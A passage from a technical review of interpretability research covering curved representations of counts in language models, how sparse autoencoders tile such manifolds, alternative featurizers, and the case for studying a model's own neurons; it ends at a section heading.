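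Ripples cause some false matches between distant counts, but attention gives these matches little weight. It converts scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. If the scores are ten times the similarities in the table, a true match gets about 3,000 times the weight of the false match at 180° (e¹⁰/e² = e⁸ ≈ 3,000).

Ripples also mean that a researcher who keeps only the first few principal components may discard important information. Olah warned in 2024 that components that look like noise may be needed to keep nearby values distinct.

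### Two descriptions of one curve

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the latents and the curve are both valid descriptions of the count. The count can be read either from which latents are active and how strongly, or from the position on the curve. Apart from the latents' reconstruction error, the two descriptions carry the same information.

This is possible because a latent is a threshold applied to a weighted sum. Along the curve, each weighted sum is a broad wave, and the threshold removes most of it and leaves a bump, as in Sengupta and colleagues' theory of localised tuning. The residual stream thus contains something close to a basis code, with about six shared coordinates, and the latents turn it into a tiling code. A Fourier description of the curve supports this reading, since it captures at most 10 percentage points less variance than the same number of principal components. A rotation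 can also slide a Fourier curve along itself, as the boundary heads require, which would not be true of an arbitrary curve with the same number of bends.

The researchers began by fitting probes and copying activations, but it was from the latents that they learned that the model kept separate representations of the count and the line width, and that it stored the width only at line breaks. Dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to line breaks until the researchers plotted the latents' activity against the count in artificial text.

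Describing the representation as a curve made the mechanism simpler to explain. If ten latents represent the count and ten represent the width, describing how a head compares them takes up to 100 pairwise interactions, while the geometric description needs only a rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra detail a "complexity tax". They also used the geometry to predict more boundary heads, since one head could not produce the curvature they saw, and then found those heads.

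A researcher can plot a curve against the count only after realising that the count matters, and many concepts in language have no obvious numerical scale. Gurnee and colleagues used only latents for the parts of the task that depended on the meaning of the next word. Their claim that the curve and the latents are equivalent descriptions is well supported for the count, but they do not have the same evidence for concepts that nobody has parametrised.

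### Repeating the study in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so other researchers cannot check the original measurements. Several groups have looked for similar structure in models with public weights.

The broadest attempt is T-Tech's informal *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), in which Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky tested several families of models on 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9% of the line breaks and Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. The largest GPT-2 model predicted only 19.7%, though it is several times the size of Pythia-410m. In the models that did well, the average activations formed smooth curves, and three principal components usually captured more than 93% of the variance. Latents in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had hill-shaped tuning curves, with peaks spread over almost the whole line.

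These results support the existence of the curve and the latents, but not the rest of the mechanism, because T-Tech did not intervene on the models or study boundary heads. T-Tech also reports that the curves in the stronger models complete a turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width. This is weak evidence about how the models count, because the study tested only one width and the period could just reflect the range that the analysis covered.

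In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide the missing causal test for the curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Three components captured 96.8% of the variance of the average activations. Removing them sharply increased the model's errors, while removing three random directions had little effect. They also trained the model to bring its curve closer to an ideal helix, without giving it the correct line-break positions. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3.

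The helix is necessary for the model to count well, but most of the improvement came from changes elsewhere in the model's activity. Copying the cleaner helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it further, to 4.6, but barely changed the helix.

Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that, in a small transformer trained from scratch, the curve representing the character count emerged just as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the subspace had no effect early in training but did more damage as the curve formed.

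In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) report the closest replication of the head mechanism. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words and found three heads that tracked the distance to the end. One was most active early in the sentence, another became active in the middle, and the third peaked just before the end. The same heads helped the model continue lists of random strings. Their keys encoded the target length and their queries encoded the current position. The keys and queries lay on matching curves, and were most similar when the position equalled the target length.

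Dunefsky and colleagues also changed the stored length by replacing the activations at the ends of earlier strings with activations from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then ended the next string at roughly the shorter length. The experiment shows that the same arrangement exists in a second model and serves tasks other than line breaking. The evidence isn't fully independent, because two of the three authors worked on the original study.

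### Other ordered quantities

In the ICML workshop paper *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested whether the pattern extends beyond counting characters. They studied four tasks in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B: how deeply brackets are nested, how far Python code is indented, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number. For the Gemma models, they also took the 20 latents that varied most with each quantity and counted those whose peak activation was more than three times their mean.

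| Quantity | Axes for 90% of the variance of the averages | Peaked latents out of 20 (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 15, 9 |
| Table column | 1 | Not reported |
| Table row | 1–4 | 8, 10 |
| Indentation | 2–3 | 7, 8 |
| Order of magnitude | 4–5 | 12, 10 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that latents tile one-dimensional manifolds for bracket depth and table columns. For rows and indentation, the latents mainly responded to the lowest value, such as unindented code. For order of magnitude, the tuning curves were erratic, and no latent rose or fell steadily. Only the erratic curves count against tiling here, because a tiling code doesn't need latents that rise or fall steadily.

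The evidence for tiling is weaker than Bassi and Tomar's conclusion suggests. In Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for bracket depths from 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only depth 0 was clearly different. If ten of eleven averages coincide, a single axis captures all the variance among them, even though the ten have no order. A probe for bracket depth was right 99% of the time on its training data but only 53–57% of the time on new data. Of the three latents that Bassi and Tomar present as examples of tiling, one detects depth 0, one rises steadily with depth, and one peaks at the greatest depth, so none peaks inside the range. For table columns, they do not report how many latents were tuned.

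One proposed explanation is that the simple structure occurs for quantities a model can read from a single token, but this seems doubtful. A closing bracket looks the same at any depth, so a model has to use the earlier brackets to determine its depth. The choice of variable may explain the poor result for numbers. If these models represent numbers with periodic coordinates, as Llama-3.1-8B does for sums, sorting numbers by order of magnitude will average over the periodic structure.

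Bassi and Tomar also looked for heads that "twist" a manifold. They measured the distances between average activations, both before and after applying each head's query weights, and scored the head by how much the pattern of distances changed. Qwen3-4B scored much higher for indentation than the Gemma models (up to 0.80, compared with 0.33), and its high-scoring heads kept the levels in order. But a pure rotation preserves every distance, so an ideal boundary head would score zero. A high score means that a head distorts a curve, whereas a test for boundary heads would have to measure whether the head aligns that curve with another one.

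Finally, Bassi and Tomar replaced the part of each activation that lay in the top three directions with the same part from a token with a different value. This made the probes much less accurate, while changing three random directions usually made almost no difference. The result shows that information about the quantity is concentrated in the top three directions but, as they acknowledge, not that the models use those directions when they generate text.

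## What sparse autoencoders do to a curved representation

The ten latents tuned to the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku belong to a dictionary that researchers trained on the model, not to the model itself. Their narrow tuning might reflect how the model stores the count, but the SAE's training objective gives good reason to suspect that it comes from how such dictionaries learn.

An SAE receives an activation x, a list of d numbers, and computes the latents' activations as z = ReLU(xW). Here W is a table of learned weights, and the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. The SAE then rebuilds x as zD, the sum of the latents' directions weighted by their activations. Each row of D is one latent's direction and has length 1. Training adjusts W and D to minimise

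|x − zD|² + λR(z),

where the first term is the reconstruction error, R(z) is a penalty on activity, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. In the standard design, R(z) is the sum of the activations, known as the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

### Why sparsity favours local pieces

Suppose a model represents directions as points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Four latents pointing east, north, west and south can rebuild every point exactly. A point at 45° needs an activation of 0.71 from each of the east and north latents, for a total of 1.41. A latent pointing straight at it would need an activation of 1, so the L1 penalty favours adding such a latent.

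With n evenly spaced latents, the two nearest to any point can rebuild it exactly, and the average sum of their activations is

tan(π/n)/(π/n).

The total activation falls towards 1 as n grows. It can't go below 1, because directions of length 1 need a total activation of at least 1 to add up to a vector of length 1. Training a TopK SAE similarly favours using more latents. If only one latent can be active at a time, adding latents puts the nearest one closer to each point and reduces the error.

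| Latents on the circle | Average L1 penalty with exact reconstruction | Average squared error with one active latent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.006 |

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on such a circle. The latents of larger SAEs divided the circle into smaller arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. These latents have tuning curves like those of head-direction cells, although the circle itself has no preferred directions.

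### Capture, shattering and dilution

A real activation represents many things at once, so an SAE has to separate a curve from whatever else is present. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, model an activation as a sum of points on a few manifolds,

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), with i in S.

S is the set of active manifolds, a small fraction of the total. The point mᵢ lies on manifold i, and fᵢ maps it into activation space. For the phrase "a hot Tuesday", one term might come from a curve for temperature and another from the circle of weekdays. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to the usual assumption that each concept has one direction. Bhalla and colleagues treat the manifold model as a working description and do not claim that networks follow it exactly.

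They say that an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents rebuilds all of it. If the manifold has embedding dimension k, the group may have at most k latents, and the error

|x − Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ|, with i in the group,

must stay below some tolerance ε at every point x on the manifold. The latents then act as shared coordinates, as in a basis code.

An SAE can also tile the manifold, and Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In shattering, each latent covers its own region, and moving along the manifold turns one latent off and the next one on. In dilution, several latents cover each region and their ranges overlap heavily, so the manifold takes up many more latents than it has dimensions. All three arrangements can give a low reconstruction error, so a low error doesn't show which one an SAE has learned.

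### When capture is possible

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows under certain conditions. Let the manifold lie in a k-dimensional flat subspace, and let μ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. The theorem requires three things:

- k of the latents' directions span exactly the manifold's subspace.
- μ < 1/(2k − 1), so no two directions in the dictionary are too similar.
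- The reconstruction error on the manifold is at most λ (here an error bound, unrelated to the penalty's weight).

Orthogonal matching pursuit, used with this dictionary, then captures the manifold with an error proportional to λ. This idealised procedure repeatedly picks the direction that best fits the part of the activation not yet accounted for. The proof relies on older results about when such a search is guaranteed to find the right group.

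For a circle, k is 2 and μ must be below 1/3, so every pair of directions must be more than about 70.5° apart. The eight-latent tiling in the example above fails this condition because neighbouring latents are only 45° apart. The theorem therefore assumes a dictionary that has not tiled the circle, and it doesn't show that training will produce such a dictionary. It also allows negative activations, which an ordinary SAE does not have. With only positive activations, two latents can cover only a wedge of a circle centred on the origin, and at least three are needed to cover the whole circle.

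To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark from eight types of manifold: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six variants of each, scaled the resulting 48 manifolds to the same average size, and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs on two million such points, using 512 latents with between 3 and 25 active at a time.

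Each manifold's score was the share of its variance reconstructed by the few latents whose directions best explained it. The score peaked when the SAE could use about four latents. With fewer, the SAEs shattered manifolds across latents that also represented other manifolds. With many more, redundant latents fired at every point, which is called dilution.

At the peak, the SAE probably does not fully capture the manifolds. Four manifolds from this collection have about ten dimensions in total, on average, so four active latents cannot supply all of their coordinates. The benchmark does show that changing the number of active latents, which the researcher chooses, can move the same data from one regime to another.

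### Curves in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then collected activations from the 19th layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B for prompts that varied one quantity, such as "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and plotted the main principal components. Weekdays formed a circle, years a helix, and temperatures and ages something closer to a line. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it.

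To test whether the model uses these structures, the researchers moved an activation in small steps from the average activation for one value to the average for the next. As it moved from Wednesday to Thursday, the probability that the model answered "Wednesday" fell smoothly and the probability of "Thursday" rose. They report similarly predictable changes for colour and for temperature, where the possible answers ranged from "freezing" to "burning".

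These experiments show that an activation's position in this region affects the model's answers. The smoothness is weaker evidence, because any gradual change to a network's activations changes its output gradually. The steps also followed straight lines between neighbouring averages, so the test cannot show whether the model uses the curve itself or only a subspace that contains it.

The researchers trained SAEs of five designs on the same layer, using 500 million tokens of text. The designs were the standard L1 SAE, TopK, BatchTopK (which caps the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs), JumpReLU (which gives each latent a learned threshold) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries within larger ones). The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For the main analysis, they kept the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

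None of the designs captured the manifolds compactly. As the researchers used more latents to rebuild a manifold, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents passed the manifold's embedding dimension, then levelled off. Individual latents rebuilt local patches, and together the patches approximated the curve in nearly straight pieces. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

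In representations of years, most of the SAEs had some latents that each responded to a particular final digit, and so became active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. A latent of the first kind has a tuning curve with many peaks, like a grid cell's. Identifying a year requires both its final digit and its decade. In representations of weekdays, different latents responded most strongly to different days.

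### Grouping the pieces

A researcher who examines latents one by one may never notice a curve that is spread over many of them. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the paper by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind it, gives temperature as an example. One latent is labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and another has a label about extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but neither suggests a continuous scale.

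One remedy is to group latents that point in similar directions, which is how Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles. This can fail because latents that belong to one manifold need not be similar. Under capture, the latents for a circle's two coordinates can be perpendicular. If eight latents tile the circle, the cosine similarity between two of them is 0.71 for neighbours, 0 for latents a quarter-turn apart and −1 for opposite ones. Most unrelated latents are also nearly perpendicular to one another, so a rule strict enough to exclude them would split the circle.

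Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by when they are active. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, then fit an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe interacting magnets. It gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum covers every pair of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how latents i and j depend on each other once the rest of the population is known. For two latents that are each active half the time, a coupling of 1 makes them e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be in the same state as in different states. A coupling of −1 reverses the odds.

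A coupling, unlike a correlation, is conditioned on the other latents. If latents for "goal" and "referee" are often active together only because both depend on a latent for football, they are correlated, but the coupling between them is zero.

Two latents with a positive coupling tend to be active together, as the coordinates of a captured manifold should be. When the coupling is negative, one latent tends to be inactive while the other is active, which is what shattering produces. Diluted manifolds produce both kinds of coupling. Since either sign can indicate that latents share a manifold, the method searches for groups with strong couplings of any sign, then keeps those whose activity has only a few main principal components.

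The signs of the couplings between latents do not always identify the regime. When an SAE covers a circle with latents pointing east, north, west and south, the east and west latents are never active together, so the couplings are mixed even though the SAE uses only two latents per dimension.

The researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising couplings clearly separated the three groups, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is. Similarity of direction and ordinary correlation did not. The test was small, with only nine hand-picked latents, and it gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure.

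When applied without labels to a BatchTopK SAE, the full method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a manifold nobody had been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call such analysis "a workaround, not a solution". Latents with mixed selectivity take part in several manifolds and blur the pattern of activity, and no grouping can be better than the tiling it starts from. Dilution, the regime in which they found real SAEs, causes the most trouble because its mixed couplings don't form well-defined groups. Concepts that often appear together in text also make grouping harder, because their latents can have real couplings without sharing a manifold.

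### When tiling crowds out rarer features

Tiling also uses up latents that could represent something else. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a decision about how to divide N latents among the features in the data. If feature i appears with probability pᵢ, and the loss on it is Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it gets nᵢ latents, the best division minimises

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N.

If each feature is simply present or absent, one latent removes almost all of a feature's loss and a second adds nothing, so an SAE with N latents learns the N most common features. But if a feature is a manifold whose loss keeps falling as it gets more latents, an extra latent for a common manifold can reduce the total loss more than the first latent for a rare feature.

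The outcome depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the ith most common feature be proportional to i^−(1+α), and let the loss on each feature fall as n^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of features that the SAE discovers grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)),

so the share of latents that find new features shrinks towards zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents find only five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated data in which only the most common feature was a manifold. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered just 3 million features.

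They could not determine whether real SAEs are in this regime. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, they measured a β of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. Their estimates of α are less reliable. They inferred values of 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents are active in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, where frequency falls with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. But under their formula, any positive α gives a slope steeper than −1. Taken at face value, the measured slopes imply a negative α, in which case tiling would not crowd out other features.

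Their best evidence against the problem comes from manifolds that vary in intensity. When they let the points lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2 units from the origin, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. The weekday features that Engels and colleagues found also vary in intensity, and they form a cone.

The SAE's fixed thresholds are the probable cause. If a latent is active only when an activation extends more than 0.92 along its direction, it responds within about 23° of that direction on a circle of radius 1, within 63° at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5. It therefore can't represent the same narrow range of directions at every intensity. A TopK SAE selects latents by rank, and doubling an activation barely changes the ranking. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which both use thresholds, so their result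 may not hold for TopK.

They also looked for signs of tiling in real dictionaries. If many latents tile one small manifold, they should point in almost the same direction. They found few such latents in a Gemma Scope layer. For one dictionary, they checked the latents that had a close neighbour, and none of those neighbours ever activated. An SAE trained on InceptionV1 had many more near-identical pairs, but some may be duplicates.

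### What belongs to the model and what to the SAE

*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that the architecture of an SAE's encoder, including any thresholds, determines the shape of the region each latent can respond to. A latent with a fixed threshold responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent responds only where its pre-activation is among the k largest, which gives a region shaped more like a wedge. Each latent can have a single clear meaning only if the model's concepts occupy regions of the shape that the SAE allows. Bhalla and colleagues saw these differences in Llama, where the SAE designs divided the space around the weekday circle in different ways.

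Some dictionaries can't separate overlapping manifolds at all, because they store points instead of directions and rebuild each activation as a weighted average of nearby stored points. If an activation combines a weekday and a colour, the stored points represent combinations such as Tuesday with red, and none represents Tuesday alone. Bhalla and colleagues prove that when the two manifolds lie in perpendicular subspaces and the colour vectors all have some minimum length, every stored point is at least about that far from the weekday manifold.

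The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of basic features. They moved latents between SAEs of different sizes and showed that smaller dictionaries are incomplete. They also trained "meta-SAEs" on the directions in another SAE's dictionary. Latents from a large SAE often broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller one, so the larger SAE had not found more basic units. They suggest choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, or looking for basic units by other means.

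A narrow tuning curve in an SAE is therefore poor evidence that the model has narrowly tuned parts. The number of tuned latents, the width of their curves and the points where one takes over from the next all depend on the SAE. Inverted encoding models have a similar problem, since the recovered curve takes the shape that the experimenter assumed. An SAE is less constrained because it learns its directions from the data, without the experimenter specifying which variable matters. This is why its latents could point researchers to the separate line-width representation in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

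Some properties of tuned latents do reflect the model. A latent can follow the year only if the model's activations vary with the year. The ten-year period of the final-digit latents is unlikely to come from the SAEs, because nothing in their designs favours that period and most of them showed it. Linear probes also recovered a period of ten, among others, in Feucht and colleagues' report on sums in Llama-3.1-8B.

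Structure that appears across several SAEs is more likely to belong to the model, so comparing SAEs gives a practical test. Bhalla and colleagues found that the latents of different SAEs matched poorly, both in their directions and in their activity on random text. But when they compared only points on one manifold, the SAEs gave closely matching arrangements of those points. A curve can be divided in many equally good ways, which helps explain why SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn different latents.

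### Methods that learn manifolds directly

Instead of reassembling a curve from its pieces, an autoencoder could learn the curve's whole subspace as one unit. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the dictionary into blocks of b directions each and apply sparsity to whole blocks. Their block-sparse featurizers minimise, exactly or approximately,

½|x − zD|² + λ × (number of active blocks).

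An active block can use all of its directions without increasing the penalty, and its activations may be negative. A single two-dimensional block can therefore represent a whole circle, so cutting the circle into arcs no longer reduces the penalty. The length of a block's activity vector shows how strongly a concept is present, and its direction shows where on the manifold the activation lies. Rotating the axes within a block changes neither the penalty nor the reconstruction, so the individual axes have no special meaning. Goodfire reports that every version recovered manifolds and that removing the ReLU mattered in all of them.

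Fel and colleagues tested the method on synthetic sums of manifolds. They matched a block to each manifold and measured how much of the manifold's variance the block reconstructed. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) ran a separate test with 64 line segments and 64 curved manifolds. In one version of their data the features appeared independently, and in the other some tended to appear together. They also grouped the SAE's latents after training to make the comparison fairer to the SAE.

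| Method | Variance rebuilt, Fel and colleagues | Jerpelea and Ananthram, independent features | Jerpelea and Ananthram, correlated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, latents grouped after training | Not reported | 0.60–0.65 | 0.41–0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.93–0.97 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The scores for single latents are low almost by definition, because one latent covers only a line. Grouping latents makes up much of the shortfall when features are independent, but less when they occur together, as concepts in text often do. Both tests used data built to match the block-sparse assumption, so they show that training can find block-sparse structure when it is present, but not how common that structure is in real models.

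Blocks do not eliminate splitting. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that some manifolds were split between two blocks even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. The two blocks usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of the manifold's subspace rather than separate regions of the manifold. When they allowed eight active blocks for data with four active features, every feature was split. They reduced the problem by making overlapping blocks compete during training, which raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. On two real vision models, most features were still spread over several blocks. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) also notes that training does not always gather a concept into one block, even when the block is large enough, and uses information about the objects in an image to guide training.

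Nobody knows the true manifolds in real activations, so Fel and colleagues compared methods by how many bits they needed to describe an activation. Blocks save bits because a description has to list only the active blocks. Choosing 4 of 256 blocks takes about 27 bits, while choosing 12 of the 768 directions they contain takes about 86. For DINOv3, a vision model, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. The average block used only about three dimensions even when 16 were available.

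Some of the blocks matched physical variables. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects under a moving artificial sun, and one block followed the amount of light reaching each object, whatever the object was. In SDXL, an image generator, moving within a block for pretzels or hats produced gradual changes in the image.

Fel and colleagues also returned to the curve detectors in InceptionV1. A single block stayed active for curves at every orientation, whereas SAEs had needed many latents. Waves with one, two and three cycles per full turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance. The paper's conclusion that the many SAE latents are an artifact of the method is well supported. Fel and colleagues also argue that the original neurons read from one continuous manifold, but the waves cannot establish this, because any population of evenly spaced, tuned units has Fourier waves as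 its shared coordinates. The neurons are also part of the network, unlike the latents.

The evidence for blocks comes mostly from vision, and Fel and colleagues suspect that applying them directly to language would impose the wrong structure. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, tried a different approach on the language model Qwen 3.5. Their latents respond to squares and products of the activation's entries. For a ring of radius r in the plane of two perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂, one latent can compute

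(v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)² = r²cos²θ + r²sin²θ = r².

This latent responds equally everywhere on the ring, so its tuning curve for θ is flat. It indicates that the ring is present, and a researcher finds the position by projecting the activation onto the plane.

Latents that combine several directions reconstructed the activations better than single-direction latents, and five dimensions were enough to describe most of them. In an earlier version of this work, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) inspected about 50 promising candidates in a smaller Qwen model and found nonlinear structure in roughly half. Their search had selected these candidates, so the proportion among all latents could be much lower.

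Even these latents depend on the training settings. When Dooms and colleagues varied the strength of the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed only 15–50% between autoencoders, while the overall subspaces agreed more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested whether changing the latents changes the model's behavior.

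## The case for a model's own neurons as units

Researchers who study a model's own neurons do not have to choose a dictionary size or sparsity penalty, because training has already fixed what each neuron responds to and what it adds. Interpretability research began with neurons, and early work on image models found many that matched recognisable concepts. Much of the field later moved to learned dictionaries, but in late 2026 several researchers argued that it had given up on neurons too soon.

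### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The main reason was polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models seemed even harder to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata recalled two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers had scored the neurons of a one-layer language model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

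One possible explanation was superposition, in which a network that needs more features than it has neurons could spread each feature over several neurons and use each neuron for several features. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to do this, spreading a car feature into a set of neurons for dogs. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied the idea with a small artificial network in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

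The network takes a list of n feature values, x, and compresses it into a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx. It then tries to rebuild the original list as

ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance. When features are often present, the network represents the m most important ones in perpendicular directions and does not represent the rest. When features are rare, it stores more than m of them. For example, five features in two dimensions can settle at the corners of a pentagon.

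A simplified case shows why rarity matters. Each of the five features is either 1 or 0, their directions are 72° apart, each direction has a squared length of 1.447, and every entry of b is −0.447. If one feature is present, its own output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its two neighbours each receive 0.447, which b cancels, and the other two outputs are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. The network has rebuilt five features from two numbers without error. But if two features that are not neighbours are present together, each pushes the other's output below zero, so both disappear, and the feature between them wrongly appears at 0.447. Two or more features are present in 81% of inputs when each feature is present half the time, but in only 0.1% of inputs when each is present 1% of the time.

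If real neurons mixed features in this way, a researcher would have to separate the features before studying them, as SAEs try to do. But the toy network's compressed layer has no nonlinearity, so it resembles a transformer's residual stream more than its MLP neurons.

### Which axes matter to a model

In most current language models, an MLP layer has the "gated" form that *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives as

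MLP(h) = W_down(σ(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h).

Here h is a vector from the residual stream and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The function σ, known as Swish or SiLU, is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones. Neuron i computes a gate value gᵢ and a second value uᵢ, and its activation is σ(gᵢ)uᵢ. It then multiplies a fixed vector, the ith column of W_down, by that activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

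Rotating the residual stream need not change what the model does. If every h becomes Qh, replacing W_gate with W_gateQᵀ gives the same gate values, because QᵀQ = I. The same change to W_up preserves the up-projection values, and replacing W_down with QW_down puts the layer's output in the rotated coordinates.

This does not work for the neurons themselves, because σ acts on each one separately. For example, the simpler ReLU function turns the inputs (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that result by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the inputs first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The two results have different lengths, so no later rotation can make them equal.

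| Part of a transformer | Privileged basis? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Largely not | Neighbouring weights can compensate for a rotation |
| Query and key vectors in an attention head | Largely not | The head uses only their dot products |
| MLP neurons | Yes | The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately |
| Scores for the next token | Yes | Each score belongs to one token |

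The residual stream is not completely free of special axes. Adam, a common training algorithm, scales the update to each weight separately, which can make some coordinates stand out.

A privileged basis makes neurons reasonable units to study, but it does not guarantee that they are interpretable. When features share a ReLU neuron, one feature can push it below zero and erase what another was contributing. Whether this loss outweighs the benefit of storing more features is an empirical question.

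A gated neuron can also have large activations of either sign, because uᵢ can be positive or negative while the gate is open. Positive and negative activations add vectors in opposite directions to the residual stream. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often describe each one separately.

### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

Cammarata argues that he and others misread the original examples of superposition. He and Olah had assumed that later neurons in the car circuit would recover the car feature from the combination of dog neurons, but he now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind.

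*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the essay, gives the new readings. The supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical things that face the camera, including cars as well as dogs. The cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes, including foxes' pointed faces, flames and the spray from fireboats, and round shapes drive it in the opposite direction. Older tools searched for the image that activated a neuron most. InceptionV1's training data contained so many cats and dogs that this search tended to add whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron was detecting. Cammarata's team kept the search closer to the way real images activate the neuron and looked at what suppressed it.

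Cammarata attributes the remaining hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1 to its architecture. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as a single car neuron where a larger network had several for different kinds of car, but these neurons did not combine unrelated things.

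He calls the usual cause of apparent polysemanticity "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron that responds to one trigger starts responding to a related one, and then to another related to the second. For example, a neuron in a language model that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last triggers look unrelated unless you have seen the step between them. Superposition would allow unrelated triggers without such intermediate steps, so watching neurons change during training can help distinguish the two explanations.

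Cammarata's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of the poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor related uses, and that about 7% have two related jobs. Another 2–4% are "not yet understood". *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises this last group as looking like arbitrary mixtures, which is a stronger claim than Cammarata's, because a pole that is not yet understood might have a single job that the tools missed.

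The models, the tools and the standard of success all changed between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% cannot be attributed to changes in the networks alone. The retrained InceptionV1 is better evidence that networks themselves can become easier to read, because its size and data stayed the same. It became much easier to read without gaining any neurons, which is hard to explain if a shortage of neurons had made it hard to read.

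### How much of the activity matters

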